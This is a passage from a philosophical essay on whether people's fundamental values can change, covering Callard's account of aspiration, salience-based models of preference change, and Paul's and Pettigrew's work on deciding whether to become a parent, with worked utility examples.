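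She also objects that talk of pleasure leaves out the language people use to reason about what they value. Harriet could show Garry how a line break holds back the word he was expecting, or she could tell him that poetry is an effective way of getting pleasure. Ammann thinks most people would find the first more inviting. She quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we cannot reason about the good without "thick" concepts, which describe a thing and evaluate it at once. "Witty" and "sentimental" are examples. Anderson thinks people who try to do without such concepts become unable to appreciate many real values.

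This is a good reason not to talk about poetry as Harriet does in the second case, but a hedonist can accept it. Readers who keep checking how much they are enjoying a poem probably enjoy it less, so even someone who wanted only pleasure should think about the poem instead. The richer vocabulary counts against hedonism because it explains more of what Garry does. He rereads one poem rather than another because the first is less predictable. He argues with Harriet for an hour about a translation. He dislikes a famous poem that he admits is pleasant to hear, because he finds it sentimental. If he wanted only pleasure, it is unclear why he would hold sentimentality against the poem.

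### Did he love poetry all along?

Sometimes a person has a value for years without acting on it. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) discusses an investment banker whose story the philosopher Jean Hampton took from American newspapers. As a teenager he wanted to be a clown, but his parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked with computers in Silicon Valley, took a business degree and made a lot of money on Wall Street. He then realised that if he carried on, he would be close to death without ever having gone to clown school, so he left to enrol. His early wish is good evidence that he had wanted this all along. Garry has no such history, since he found poems dull as a teenager.

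Someone could still say that Garry's love of poetry was latent, meaning that he had it in an undeveloped form. Ammann considers this idea for children, who would need to have all their adult values already if values never changed. She imagines a child who finds every kind of violence atrocious. He might grow up to be a pacifist, or he might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep violence down. If his later values were latent, one of these outcomes was settled from the start and we didn't know which. Ammann objects that this supposes a value that nobody can observe and that doesn't help us predict what the child will believe. If the outcome instead depended on his later experiences, his early feeling did not already contain either position, and he changed when he acquired one.

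This is why Ammann counts a change in values as genuine only if it could have gone another way. But a change in a derived preference could have gone another way too. If the box had been full of chocolates, or the woman had never lifted the lid, she would still have wanted it. Ammann says the alternative must have been possible "in the relevant sense", and admits that this phrase hides some difficulties. The obvious way to make it precise is to hold fixed what the person learns. That rules out the woman's change, because she would not have kept wanting a box she knew was empty. It doesn't rule out Garry's, because he could have read the same poems and ended up bored.

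Even this version gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose the woman can have one of two identical full boxes and takes the one on the left. Nothing she wanted or knew determined which she would take, but she hasn't acquired a new value. Now suppose that Garry takes a pill that makes everyone who swallows it love poetry. His love of poetry is then inevitable, but it is still new. A preference is new in this sense when the person's earlier values, together with what they learned, did not give rise to it. The preference of the woman who opened the box did arise that way, but for Garry, with or without the pill, we have found no earlier value that could explain his love of poetry except an unspecified wish for pleasure.

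Ammann's main argument is more general. Human beings have limited minds and start life with an incomplete picture of the world, so they meet things they have never considered and have no attitude toward. New contraceptives, for instance, raised questions about sex, marriage and the role of women that earlier generations had not faced. Ammann concludes that when someone forms an attitude to something completely new to her, her values must change, since she could not have had a latent attitude to something she could not represent.

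This argument moves too quickly from new objects to new fundamental values. A swimmer who has never heard of jellyfish will want to avoid them as soon as one stings her. Her preference is new, but she can derive it from her old dislike of pain. The argument works only where a person's existing ends, together with the facts, don't determine her attitude. Someone who thinks every attitude comes from a desire for pleasure will deny that there are such cases, but we have already seen how little we learn about Garry by attributing that desire to him.

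### Working towards a value one barely grasps

Callard, an American philosopher, uses the word "aspiration" for what Garry does, which is working to acquire a value that one so far grasps only dimly. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she contrasts this with two simpler accounts of where people's values come from. One is that other people and events instil them, which leaves out the work that someone like Garry puts in. The other is that people decide to have them, but someone who can't yet see what is good about poetry is in no position to decide to value it. Callard thinks acquiring a value is more like learning than deciding.

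She also distinguishes aspiration from ambition. An ambitious person, such as someone who sets out to make a million dollars and knows exactly what she will get from it, is trying to satisfy a desire she already has, while an aspirant is trying to acquire a new one. Ambition can turn into aspiration, as when someone enters a profession for reasons that seem clear to her and then finds she has much to learn about what makes it worth doing.

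An aspirant's reason for doing all this is hard to state. Garry can't cite Harriet's reason for reading a poem, because he does not yet see in it what she sees. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) therefore introduces a new kind of reason, which she calls proleptic, or anticipatory. In the interview she says it has two faces. One appeals to the person as she is now. A student in a music class, for example, may listen to a symphony because she wants a good grade. The other points to the motives of the person she is trying to become, who will listen because of the music. The student knows that her present understanding is defective and is embarrassed that grades matter to her. As Thomason explains in a review of Callard's book *Aspiration*, such a person can act rationally on an idea of the good that she knows is not quite right.

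A desire Garry already has may not be enough to explain his efforts, though such an explanation would be simpler. If he only wanted to impress Harriet, he should be glad of a list of clever remarks that would impress her without his having to read anything. If he turns the list down because it would bring him no closer to appreciating poems, he wants something more. Callard thinks the mild liking for poetry he starts with isn't enough either. He could satisfy it by reading a short poem once a month, and she argues that a desire explains why someone tries to satisfy it, but not why he tries to make it stronger.

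Another suggestion is that Garry has a desire to have a desire, because he wants to love poetry. People often have such desires for ordinary reasons. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* Callard describes someone who joins a gym hoping to acquire an inclination to exercise, because she already wants to be healthy. Callard calls this self-cultivation, and it is consistent with the fixed-ends view. But Garry would say he wants to love poetry because there is something in it worth loving, though he can't yet say what, and not because it will make him healthy or popular. His desire to love poetry therefore depends on his grasp of its value, which is what we were trying to explain. Callard adds that his dissatisfaction with his present motives is an attempt to acquire a desire, not another desire he already has. She compares it to an arrow's flight, which she thinks can't be reduced to a list of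 the arrow's positions.

### The old self and the new one

Callard presents the problem as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from a person's old values, it is not really new, and if it does not, she did not create it. Suppose someone values E, and comes to value M on seeing that it is the means to E. She has only worked out the consequences of a value she already had. Accepting M looks like a more substantial change if she previously hated it, but then we have to ask why she accepted M instead of giving up E. If she valued E more than she hated M, her old values again decided the matter. If nothing in her old values decided it, she chose at random and acquired the new value by luck.

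The fixed-ends view amounts to much the same dilemma, with "not rational" in place of "not her own work". Callard responds by reversing the relation between the earlier self and the later one. On the usual picture, Garry's present values determine who he ought to become. Callard thinks the aspirant looks up to the person he is trying to be and judges his present efforts by that person's standards. Garry's present thoughts and desires still cause what he does in the ordinary way, so the future does not have to cause the past, but we need the later Garry's understanding of poetry to judge whether those thoughts and desires were on the right track.

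Callard illustrates the point with the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. People usually use it to show that we can't step outside our own values to examine them. Callard accepts that, but points out that the sailors can change the boat's shape as they rebuild it. They could turn a rowing boat into a warship plank by plank, without coming ashore.

The image is persuasive, but the claim about the later self is hard to defend when an aspirant fails. Two men might start out exactly like Garry and spend a year doing the same reading. One goes on to love poetry, while the other moves to a town with no classes and loses interest. Only the first has a later self who loves poems, yet the year's reading was equally reasonable for both, so whatever made it reasonable must have been available to them during that year. Callard could say that both were aiming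 at the same possible self, whether or not he came to exist. But Garry could become many people, including a jazz lover and a man content with television, and each would approve of his own tastes, so something about Garry as he is now has to determine which of them he is aiming at.

Callard might reply that poetry's value sets it apart. In the interview she says that aspiring is a way of learning what is valuable and that nobody can learn what is not the case, so nobody can become bad by aspiring. Her account therefore depends on there being facts about value to learn. It also implies that someone's ends can change without his aspiring. A man might seek out teachers and practise for years in order to enjoy humiliating people. He is not an aspirant by Callard's definition, but his fundamental values have changed as much as Garry's.

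### Are ordinary reasons enough?

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees that people try to acquire new values, but doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain it. He once hated running but wanted to enjoy it, because it cleared his mind, took him outdoors and gave him a challenge. With practice, running became easier, and he noticed things in it that he had missed, such as the satisfaction of persisting despite pain. Eventually he loved running itself. He says he had enough ordinary reasons to go for a run at each stage, although the reasons changed.

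To illustrate his example with invented numbers, suppose that at first a clear mind is worth 4 to him, being outdoors 3, the challenge 2, and the misery of running −7. A run is worth 4 + 3 + 2 − 7 = 2, so he goes. A year later the misery has shrunk to −1, and he has come to enjoy the running itself, an enjoyment worth 5. A run is now worth 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 + 5 = 13. Without the clear mind, the outdoors and the challenge, a run would have been worth −7 to him at first but would now be worth 4.

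Katsafanas also questions why the music student's two motives must form a special, two-faced reason. Callard argues that we misdescribe the student if we cite only her wish for a good grade, only the value of music, or the sum of the two. But ordinary motives often combine in this way. An athlete who wants both a challenge and a win wants opponents he can beat but might lose to. He would not be satisfied by tying his shoes together for a challenge or playing against children for a win, and we can understand him without a new kind of reason.

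Katsafanas thinks that people often act with as poor a grasp of their goals as the aspirant has of hers. Someone arguing with a friend about who is at fault may not know how much old jealousy is driving him, but he is still arguing intentionally and for a reason. The music student can say that music seems valuable to her, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to find out why, which seems enough to make sense of what she does. This also explains how the man who gave up poetry after a year could have had a reason to study it, since curiosity and respect for Harriet's judgement were available to him all along.

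I think Katsafanas is right that ordinary reasons can lead someone through the process, but his account doesn't support the view that ends are fixed. The clear mind and fresh air were reasons to run, but they were not what he loved when he came to love running itself. If his description is right, a person can reason his way, one sensible step at a time, into a situation where he gains a new end.

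A defender of fixed ends can still say that only the steps were rational, and that the love of running was a side effect. This is harder to say of Katsafanas than of the merchant, because Katsafanas was trying to gain the new end. If he had good reasons for trying to love running, and the attempt worked as he intended, it would be strange to call the result a change without a reason. The defender would have to distinguish a reason to acquire a value from a reason to value the thing itself. The two do differ, since someone who is paid to love poetry has only the first kind of reason. But Katsafanas came to like running partly because he noticed features of it that he had missed.

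### What Garry can reach from his present motives

The English philosopher Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from the motives she already has could lead her to do it. He called such reasons internal. In Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, a family of soldiers insists that Owen join the army, although he hates military life. If sound deliberation could not lead him to enlist, then on Williams's view he has no reason to.

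This view is considerably looser than the fixed-ends view, though it sounds similar. *Internal and External Reasons* (Williams, 1979) begins with a simple model on which people have a reason to do whatever will satisfy one of their desires. Williams calls the model "sub-Humean", because Hume's own views were more complex, and says it is certainly too simple. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic may believe that the petrol in front of him is gin, but he has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it. Williams also includes loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things among a person's motives. He thinks deliberation involves more than finding means to an end. Someone who vividly imagines what a course of action would be like may lose her desire for it or form a new one.

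Callard argues that proleptic reasons are not internal. Internalists like Williams start from a person's present motives and extend them by reasoning, but someone learning to value something new is not satisfying values she already has. Even a generous view of imagination doesn't help internalists much, since Garry can't use imagination to appreciate poems he lacks the experience to appreciate.

Garry's reason to study poetry is different from Harriet's reason to reread a favourite poem. Garry is curious, respects Harriet's judgement and is dissatisfied with how little he gets from the anthology. He can reason from these motives to taking the class, so his reason for taking it is internal. But deliberating from them can't give him Harriet's reason for rereading the poem. An internalist can say that he acquires that reason later, when his motives have changed. Callard thinks this misses something,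 because Garry's dissatisfaction already points beyond what he now wants. Yet the dissatisfaction is a motive he has now, and it is strong enough to get him to class on a wet evening.

So internalism can accommodate Garry's case, but only because it allows a person's motives to change. For Williams, what someone has reason to do at a given time depends on her motives at that time, so she could later have reason to do things that don't serve the ends she has today.

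### Filling in a vague end

People often don't know precisely what their ends are, though we have so far written as if they always did. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one before she can look for ways to have it. Several philosophers have concluded that people deliberate about ends as well as means. Aurel Kolnai argued for this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), against Aristotle's apparent claim that deliberation is only about means. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), held that the hard part is often finding an adequate specification of what one wants. Looking for means can then lead a person to revise that specification. Henry Richardson gave the fullest account in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). On his view, a person specifies an end by adding detail about what, where, when or how, so that achieving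 the specified end is always a way of achieving the original one.

Garry may have specified his end in this way, starting with a vague wish to do something worthwhile with his evenings, then specifying it as getting to know an art, and then as learning to read poetry. Every way of learning to read poetry is a way of getting to know an art, and in his view every way of getting to know an art is worthwhile. A defender of fixed ends could then say that Garry had one end throughout and merely became clearer about it.

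Whether specifying an end changes it depends on what would now satisfy the person. When Garry wanted to get to know an art, learning the violin would have suited him as well as learning poetry. Suppose that at the end of his two years Harriet offers him a violin and free lessons if he gives up poetry. If he would be as content with the violin, he still has only the general end, and poetry is one way of meeting it. If he would feel that he had lost something the violin could not replace, he values poetry for itself. He has then gained a fundamental preference. Earlier he was indifferent between a life with poems and a life with the violin, or had never compared them. Now he prefers the poems, and not because he thinks they serve the general end better.

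The change came after Garry specified the end, though. When he joined the class he had decided on poetry, but he would still have swapped it for the violin. He came to love poetry later, through reading it. He also differs from someone planning an evening out, who can tell for herself whether she is being entertained, because a beginner often can't tell whether he is reading a poem well. Callard emphasises that aspirants depend on teachers and friends who already love the thing to find out what they are looking for.

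In other cases, specification itself seems to change what someone values. One of Ammann's examples is Clara, who at first takes honesty to mean not knowingly saying anything false. She later concludes that it also rules out deceiving people with literally true statements, and she immediately begins to mind her own half-truths. She could have refined the value differently, such as by deciding that white lies are acceptable, or that honesty requires people to volunteer what others would want to know.

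Clara may only have discovered what honesty had always required of her. If she had cared about honesty because she didn't want people to hold false beliefs, half-truths already conflicted with her end, and she merely noticed the conflict. But if she had no such further reason, and her old idea of honesty fitted several refinements equally well, that idea can't explain why she now objects to half-truths rather than to white lies. A defender of fixed ends could insist that her end was "honesty" before and after, but an end that vague doesn't determine what she prefers, even with all the facts. Something besides information has then shaped her preferences, and since it was her own thinking about honesty, it looks very much like reasoning about ends.

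### When a different property starts to matter

Dietrich and List describe more exactly how someone like Garry might change. In their model, the properties that motivate a person, which they call salient, can change while the way he weighs properties stays the same.

*A model of non-informational preference change* gives a version with numbers. The salient dimensions form a set S. The value that a person gives to the position of an option x on dimension j is vⱼ(xⱼ), and his utility for the option is

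u(x) = the sum of vⱼ(xⱼ) over all the dimensions j in S.

Suppose Garry's evenings differ in how easy they are, how much company they offer and how interesting their language is. At first only ease and company are salient to him, but after two years of reading, language is too.

| | Ease | Company | Language | Utility at first | Utility after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading poems | −2 | 0 | 12 | −2 | 10 |
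| Going to the pub | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Watching television | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Poetry rises from last place to first, though none of the values in the first three columns has changed. Garry need not have learned anything about poems either. He might have known since school how a sonnet works, and passed an exam on it, without caring. Dietrich and List make the same point about a wine drinker who always had some information about acidity and oak without it affecting their choices. A dimension can also stop being salient without the person forgetting anything.

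They derive the formula from two assumptions. The first is that a person is indifferent between two options that are alike on every salient dimension. The second, in its simpler form, is that a newly salient dimension can change his preference between two options only if they differ on it. If at least three dimensions can affect his preferences, these assumptions guarantee that we can represent all his rankings, whatever is salient, by adding up one fixed set of values. The second assumption also limits how his preferences can change. If Garry used to prefer the pub to an evening walk and now prefers the walk, the new salience of language can't be the reason, because neither has any interesting language in it.

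However, Dietrich and List allow two interpretations of their assumptions. The assumptions can be read as psychological claims that could turn out to be false. They can also be used to test whether we have identified the right dimensions. In that case, if Garry's new liking for walks doesn't fit the assumptions, we must have left out a dimension, such as quiet.

Strohmaier and Messerli deny that a change of this kind is fundamental. They discuss the version of the theory in which an option either has a property or lacks it, and in which a fixed ranking of combinations of properties, called the weighing relation, replaces the numbers. Their objection also applies to Garry's table. The weighing relation works just like a preference, and it justifies Garry's preference for poems over the pub once language is salient. By their definition, his preference for poems is therefore derived, and on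 this account his more basic preference has stayed the same.

That conclusion follows from the model, but it reintroduces latent values in mathematical form. In the table, Garry gives the language of poems a value of 12 even when he finds them tedious. Dietrich and List say that people are typically unaware of the rankings they would have if other dimensions were salient, so the 12 might describe only how Garry would respond to poems if their language began to matter to him. Being disposed to value something in new circumstances is different from already valuing it, just as a man who would catch a cold in the rain does not already have one. On this reading, Garry's love of language is new even if the table is correct. A defender of fixed ends would need evidence from before Garry began to read that he already valued language, but by hypothesis language had no effect on his preferences then.

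Strohmaier and Messerli also doubt that the weighing always stays the same. They imagine a student whose weighing relation ranks every combination of properties that includes a lot of mathematics below having no relevant properties at all. No change in salience could make her prefer a mathematical course to one with none of these properties, yet students sometimes come to love mathematics. Katsafanas's running example raises a similar difficulty. At first the pain counted against a run, and later he enjoyed enduring it. We could say that self-control became salient while the pain counted against running as much as before, or that the value he gave to pain changed, which the model does not allow.

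Strohmaier and Messerli therefore propose a model in which the fundamental preference itself can change. Each preference has a degree of commitment, which measures how hard it is to dislodge and is separate from how strong it is. An experience changes someone's preferences only if its intensity exceeds her total commitment to the preferences she would have to give up. In their example, two medical students, Doyle and Paris, both prefer medicine to physics. Doyle's commitment is 6 and Paris's is 8. Both then witness the death of a patient, an experience with an intensity of 7. Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays. Neither has learned anything new about medicine, since both already knew that patients die.

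This fits a sudden conversion better than it fits Garry. If his commitment to preferring the pub is 6, and an evening with the anthology has an intensity of 1, even a hundred such evenings won't change his preference. The model could accommodate him if each evening also lowered his commitment a little. Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what makes commitments change, which is what we most need to understand about tastes that people acquire slowly.

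## Becoming a parent: choosing when one's values will change

Garry's love of poetry grew over two years, and he could have stopped going to the class at any time. A new parent's priorities may change within weeks, and she can't undo her decision if she dislikes the result. She has to decide beforehand, when she may not know what parenthood is like or what she will care about as a parent.

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people cannot rationally choose whether to have a child in the way they are usually told to. The usual advice is to imagine life with and without a child, and pick the life that seems better from the inside. Paul compares someone who follows this advice to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the science of colour, but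 she learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves the room. Paul adds that until then Mary can't know whether she will find red delightful or frightening, so she can't say how good it would be to see it. On Paul's view, a childless person is in the same position because nothing she has done is enough like holding and looking after her own newborn child. She therefore can't assign being a parent a utility in an expected-utility calculation.

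Paul acknowledges that people have other reasons for and against having children, such as the effect on the environment or a wish to leave descendants. But she says the experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh these, so someone who can't estimate its value can't estimate the overall value of having a child either.

### What a parent learns and what she comes to want

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. It is epistemically transformative if it teaches her what something is like that she could not have learned otherwise. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. A transformative experience in the full sense does both, and Paul thinks having a child is one for most people.

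Tasting durian, a fruit, is an example of the first kind without the second. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, you can't learn how it will taste to you, or how much you will like it, from hearing that it smells like dead rats or that people either love it or despise it. Someone who tries it and spits it out has learned how it tastes to her, but she still wants pleasant food, as she did before. Her case is like that of the yellow box, except that she has to try the durian to find out whether she likes it. The fixed-ends view can easily explain why she never buys another one.

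Only personal transformation threatens the view, and it can happen even to someone who already knows what their new life will be like. A man who grew up rich, gave up his money on principle and then drifts back towards luxury knows exactly what he is returning to, but he may be giving up ends that he held for their own sake.

Much of the debate about Paul's argument concerns whether people can know beforehand what parenthood is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several attempts to show that they can. Elizabeth Harman suggests that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence about it. Paul answers that if Harman's earlier experience was similar enough to parenthood, it had already transformed her before she had a child. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from what babysitting is like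 and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that even partial knowledge of what an experience is like is often enough to estimate how desirable it would be. The critics have some empirical support from the philosophers Mathony and Messerli, who compared studies of how well people predict their own happiness and found that people did no worse for experiences likely to be transformative than for others.

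Even if the critics are right, the second kind of transformation remains a problem. Suppose a woman could foresee in perfect detail that she would come to care more about her child's first tooth than about her career. She would still have to decide whether to choose by her current priorities or by the ones she would have as a parent.

A defender of fixed ends could say, however, that she gains no new end, because she always wanted someone to love and the child provides this. An example in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) makes this hard to believe. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without this risk. At present she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably bond so strongly with her child that she will prefer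 having had this child to having had the healthy one.

Deborah's ranking of the same two lives has reversed, so by Bradley's condition for possible worlds her fundamental preferences have changed. She now values a particular person who did not exist when she made her decision. The reversal does not come from learning that a high risk of cancer is less bad than she thought, or from a general wish for someone to love, which the healthy child would have satisfied equally well. A defender of fixed fundamental values could say that she always wanted the good of whichever child she came to love, but before she conceived, this wish gave her no reason to prefer the sick child, and afterwards she would refuse to exchange that child for any other, however lovable.

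Most people would not call this love a mistake. They would also say that Deborah should wait, even though she would be glad later if she did not. So someone's later approval of a choice is not always a good reason to make it.

### Putting the unknown utility into the outcome

Pettigrew, a philosopher who spent over a decade trying to decide whether to adopt a child, makes two proposals that are easy to confuse. One is a reply to Paul's claim that the utility of being a parent is unknowable. Pettigrew proposes to treat uncertainty about one's own utilities the way decision theory already treats uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain.

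Suppose a woman asks many parents who were once in her position. For 40 per cent of them, having a child has a utility of 2, and for the other 60 per cent it has a utility of 4. She doesn't know which group she would join. She therefore divides the outcome "I become a parent" into two more detailed ones, "I become a parent and its utility for me is 2" and "I become a parent and its utility for me is 4". She knows the utility of each of these, because it is part of the description. Her expected utility for having a child is

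0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

If remaining childless is worth 3 to her, she should have the child.

The average utility of being a parent can be negative even when most parents give it a positive value. In Pettigrew's illustration, 10 per cent of parents put the utility of being a parent at 10, 60 per cent put it at 3 and 30 per cent put it at −12. The expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8, so someone for whom childlessness is worth 0 should remain childless.

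Paul objects that a person who decides from statistics about other people is not choosing authentically, because she has left out her own point of view. Pettigrew replies that she consults the statistics only because they are evidence about herself. He contrasts her with someone who settles a moral question by following the majority, without taking the majority's opinion as evidence of his own. Sarah Moss worries instead that the woman can't rule out that she belongs to a smaller group, such as adoptive parents or parents with little help from relatives, for whom the figures are quite different. That is a good reason to look for better figures, but as Pettigrew points out, a doctor choosing a treatment has the same difficulty, so it isn't unique to parenthood.

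Paul proposes that people choose according to how much they value discovering what parenthood is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. Pettigrew finds this arbitrary. Even if we may ignore the quality of the experience because we can't know it, he sees no reason to ignore everything else we care about except discovery.

### A fixed end one level up?

The calculation that gave 3.2 uses the same formula before and after the woman becomes a parent. This may show that her only end throughout is a life of high utility, and that having a child is a means to it, but that depends on what the 2 and the 4 measure.

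The numbers might measure how much she would enjoy being a parent. If enjoyment is all she cares about, her ends are fixed, and she is like someone about to taste a durian. Or the numbers might measure how strongly she would prefer being a parent once she was one. To use those numbers in her present calculation, she has to adopt her later self's valuation as her own, and decision theory does not require her to do so. Deborah can be sure that her later self would assign a utility of 10 to having had the sick child, and still assign that life a utility of −10 now.

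Pettigrew calls the claim that people have a fixed end of this higher kind the Unchanging Utility Solution, and he thinks it is right about some cases. For example, he enjoys lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate ice cream on Mondays, and the reverse on Fridays. If a friend offers on Monday to bring him a tub on Friday, he should ask for chocolate. He values the pleasure of eating throughout the week, and only the dessert that gives him more of it changes. His brother, who loathed broccoli, once joked that he didn't want to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. The joke works because he would obviously enjoy eating broccoli if he liked it.

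It is much harder to say which fundamental value stays fixed for Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity slightly more than directing her own work. The police job offers very little self-direction and would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects the training to make her value conformity more, and then the job would suit her very well. Pettigrew's best candidate for what she values all along is being in situations she approves of at the time. We could then calculate the utility of a whole life by adding up how far she gets what she wants at each moment in it.

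Pettigrew has two objections to the proposal. First, suppose Chinara longs to have written a novel. While she is writing, she will not yet have what she wants, and by the time she finishes, she will no longer care about having written one. If satisfaction at the time were her only end, it would be pointless for her to write the book. But surely it is not irrational to work towards something one values. Second, the proposal makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Aneri would have to join the police simply because she would end up more satisfied, however much her values had to change. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up whenever other values would be easier to satisfy.

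We can push this objection further by imagining a drug that makes people want nothing except to sit in a quiet room. Anyone whose only fundamental end was to get whatever she wanted at the time should be eager to take it, since her new desire would be easy to satisfy. Hardly anyone would be eager, so almost no one has this kind of higher-level end beforehand.

### Averaging over past, present and later selves

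Pettigrew's other proposal, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, accepts that a person's values change. He describes himself as a collective of selves who exist at different times and value different things. He chooses for all of them, so he should use an average of their utilities, weighted by how much each self ought to count. He does not average their credences in the same way, because his present credences should already reflect the evidence his past selves had.

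In his calculation for Aneri, she values police work at 3 and conservation work at 5. If she joins the police, her later self will value police work at 10. If she becomes a conservation officer, her values will stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives a share α of the weight to her present self and the rest to her later self. The police job is then worth 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation job is worth 5α + 5(1 − α) = 5. The police job is worth more only if α is less than 5/7. So her later self's greater satisfaction can justify joining the police, but not if her present self counts for much more than her later one.

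Past selves also matter when someone has already changed her mind once. For example, a woman may have dreamed for years of having a family and now prefer to travel, but she would come to love being a parent if she had a child. Each number in the table is the utility that one of her selves assigns to a life. The later self in each column is the self she would become in that life.

| | Weight | Having a child | Travelling |
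|---|---|---|---|
| Past self | 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| Present self | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Later self | 0.3 | 10 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 5.4 | 4.9 |

With these weights, she should have a child, although she would now rather travel. But if we move a tenth of the weight from her later self to her present self, having a child falls to 4.7 while travelling stays at 4.9, so she should travel.

The choice of weights therefore matters a great deal, and Pettigrew thinks rationality alone does little to settle it. He suggests that we may owe something to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit us. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he allows us to give less weight to later selves who will share fewer of our memories and beliefs, and he gives more weight to selves whose values are close to our present ones. These suggestions are sensible, but they don't produce numbers like 0.3. Some of them are also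 moral claims, and it would be odd if a woman had to settle what she owes her twenty-year-old self before she could choose rationally.

Another objection is that the two selves' utilities may not be comparable. As with temperature, we can choose the zero and the size of the unit. If we halve all the utilities of Aneri's later police self, they still describe the same preferences, because every gap between outcomes shrinks in proportion. But police work is now worth 3α + 5(1 − α), which is below 5 as long as her present self has any weight. Neither self's preferences determine whether the later self's utility for police work should be 10 or 5.

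Pettigrew considers several ways to fix a common scale. One is to give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best outcome 1. He objects that a man could then raise the utility of his lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse torture to put at the bottom of the scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we imagine ourselves in each person's place and ask which position we would prefer. But if Paul is right, a childless woman can't put herself in the place of the parent she might become. Pettigrew prefers to match intervals, by finding a difference between two outcomes that matters equally to both selves. For example, if police training doesn't change how much Aneri dreads a broken leg, we could measure her other preferences against that dread.

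So we may need some stable values to measure how much the others have changed. The fixed-ends view requires much more than this. Aneri's dread of a broken leg could stay the same all her life without explaining why she came to love following orders.

### Preferences about preferences

Another suggestion is to look for fixed values among a person's preferences about her own preferences. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to want it. In *Big Decisions* (2006), Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that someone facing a choice that would change her should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. In Pettigrew's version, a man who would rather remain childless also wishes he were someone who wanted children. If he follows that wish, he should adopt.

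This works well for some people. Giang, a character in one of Pettigrew's examples, values seriousness and sees no point in joking with his friends, but he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more. This gives him a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, who has the balance right and is likely to influence him. A defender of fixed ends can cite Giang as an example by saying that his real end is to be a balanced person and that he is changing his lesser preferences to become one.

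But preferences about preferences can change too, often along with the preferences they are about. A woman may want to travel and be glad she wants to. After having a child, she may want to stay at home and be equally glad of that. Which set of preferences she would rather have therefore depends on when she is asked. She could turn to third-level preferences, like those of someone who wishes she preferred Handel to television talent shows, then dislikes herself for the snobbery of that wish. But these can change too, and few people have any fourth-level preferences.

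Pettigrew also doubts that higher-order preferences should take priority. If the man who wants to remain childless wishes he wanted children, his preferences conflict, and he could resolve the conflict by changing either one, because the wish has no special authority just for being about the other preference. He might conclude that he doesn't really want to be the kind of man who wants children, and that he only felt he ought to be.

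### What people weigh, and how parents change

Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli argued in *Transformative Decisions* (2018) that people may be able to choose rationally without knowing what parenthood is like, provided other things matter enough to them. In their model, a person gives each consideration a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then scores each option from 0 to 1 on each consideration.

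Suppose her partner's wishes have a weight of 0.40, money has 0.35 and the experience of being a parent has 0.25. Her partner very much wants a child, so on that value having one scores 1 and remaining childless scores 0. Money favours neither option, so both score 0.5. Leaving out the experience score, having a child gets 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575 and remaining childless gets 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, remaining childless would reach only 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so she can rank the options without knowing the experience score. If the experience had a weight above 0.5, though, its unknown score could reverse the ranking whatever the other scores were.

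Reuter and Messerli then asked people how important they considered various factors in decisions such as whether to have a child. People generally did not give the experience so much weight that the options could not be ranked. Parents and people without children gave similar weights. This matters for the model because a woman whose weights changed when she became a parent might then rank the options differently.

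Vladimir Chituc, L. A. Paul and Molly Crockett criticised this evidence in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions* (2021). They attribute the low weight on experience to evaluability bias, a tendency to give more weight to what one can assess. Childless people can find out what their partner wants and what childcare costs, but not what it will be like to be a parent, so they may give the experience less weight without caring about it any less. If this were the whole explanation, however, parents should give the experience more weight, since they know what it is like. Their weights are similar to those of childless people, which counts somewhat against the criticism, although they might have been thinking of how the decision looked to them before they had children.

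Similar weights also don't show that parents' ends have stayed the same. Comparing parents with people who have no children doesn't measure how any one person changed. And the weights are for broad categories like money and experience, so Deborah might give the same weights before and after her child is born, even though her child has become the most important thing in her life.

A better way to look for change is to question the same people before and after they have a child. Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues did this in *Value Change in Men and Women Entering Parenthood* (2018) and found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards what psychologists call conservation values. These include security, conformity and tradition, and contrast with values such as independence and novelty.

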